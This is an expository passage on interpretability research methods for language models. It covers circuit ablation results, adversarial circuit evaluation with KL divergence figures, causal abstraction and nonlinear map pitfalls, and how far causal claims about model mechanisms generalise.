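The circuit did so well because the test ablates every connection outside it, including those that would signal the repetition of "Mary". The duplicate-token heads then receive information only about the second "John", and later heads suppress "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, some heads respond about equally to both repetitions. Restoring ten connections for each extra "Mary" lowered the circuit's margin from above the model's to below it. The gap between the two margins shrank a lot when "Mary" occurred three times, but only slightly when it occurred twice.

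The model also did better when "Mary" came before "John" in the first clause. Nainani and colleagues traced this to a head in layer 2 that attends mainly to whichever name comes first. This head was already in the original circuit, but the original sentences repeated only one name, so they could not show how the head affects the choice between two repeated names. All 26 heads stayed in the circuit for every version of the sentence, so their consistency did not reveal that the three-step description was incomplete.

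Failures can also occur on ordinary sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits perform indirect object identification, complete phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, and fill in the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The researchers paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 others that supplied activations for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, which is 0 when the two are identical.

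| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for predicting later years was more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

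This was a severe test, because the ablated parts could receive activations from a sentence about a different object and place, whereas the original datasets for indirect objects changed only the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the substituted sentence and not from a gap in the circuit. That seems likely for the Python circuit, since seven of its ten worst cases used the same substitute, and the circuit then tended to predict that substitute's parameter, "file".

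More recently, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) maps where a proposed procedure holds by dividing the inputs into a group whose members pass the interchange tests with one another and a group on which the procedure fails. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this division. If the model used another method on 5% of inputs, and every swap involving one of them failed, about 90% of random pairs would still pass ($0.95^2$).

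### Choosing a procedure in advance

To test for a carry, a researcher must already know that column addition uses one. But for many tasks, such as judging whether a statement about sport is plausible, nobody can write down a complete, correct procedure.

Huang and colleagues reply that partial knowledge can be enough. Their multiple-choice questions ranged from abstract algebra to international law, but they used only one variable, the position of the chosen option. It gave the best predictions when they added the misleading option, though it beat confidence by only 0.04. They also point to automated methods for proposing variables. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) requires even less knowledge. For a carry, the investigator specifies only the sums the model should give with and without it, not a full model of column addition. Someone still has to know which answers the variable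 would change.

A procedure can also be correct without being the one a particular network uses. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both add perfectly, but a search for the Clock's variables might fail in a network that uses the Pizza. Failing to find a carry is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a general procedure for addition, because it may use one without carries.

### Maps that do the calculation themselves

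DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible map between a network's activations and a procedure's variables, they can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for it. The proof also requires that:

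- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order

The first two conditions mean that the map can recover the input from the activation and calculate any variable itself. The third means that it can then produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer. So a perfect score may reflect a calculation in the map rather than the network.

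Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer nonlinear map and got almost perfect interchange accuracy on indirect object identification from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model at every stage of training, including with its random starting weights. The method also worked on smaller Pythia models that never learned the task.

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Some variables may also have no linear representation. Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal justification for preferring linear maps.

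Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map failed on the new names. Predicting the model's errors is a further check. A map that worked out the right answer from any input would make swaps succeed whether the model was right or wrong, so it could not distinguish correct outputs from errors. The linear maps that Huang and colleagues used could distinguish them on several kinds of changed input, so it is unlikely that the maps alone computed the answers.

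### Evidence from one set of interventions

Even a sound test covers only certain interventions and prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a name mover head in GPT-2 small. If patching this head changes the answer, the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested, but the head may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not occur on every similar sentence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported.

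Several explanations may fit the same evidence and differ only in what they predict for tests that nobody has run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Testing a model on longer sums could similarly distinguish a patchwork from column addition.

The intervention also needs a precise description. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a causal model makes predictions only when paired with an interpretation that links its interventions to real actions. For example, "set the carry to 0" could mean changing one direction in the residual stream or replacing the whole vector, and only the first is likely to leave the digits unchanged.

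Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which effect they measured, which interventions they used, and which alternatives remain. They also recommend testing both whether a component can restore a behaviour and whether removing it disrupts the behaviour. To predict whether a causal effect found in one setting holds in another, they use transportability theory, which gives conditions under which it does. Applying these conditions requires knowing which parts of the mechanism the new setting changes. For example, if later heads use only a name's position, replacing English names with Chinese ones should not affect those heads as long as earlier layers still compute the position.

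Counterfactual simulation partly answers the objection by repeating the test on each new input. It still assumes that the variable stays in the same place and that the model has no other reliable way to reach the answer. The first assumption would be harder to justify for longer sums. The test on two-digit sums locates only the carry from the ones column to the tens, but a twenty-digit sum can need a carry at every column. A researcher would have to find the additional carries and check that swapping each one changes the next column as column addition requires.
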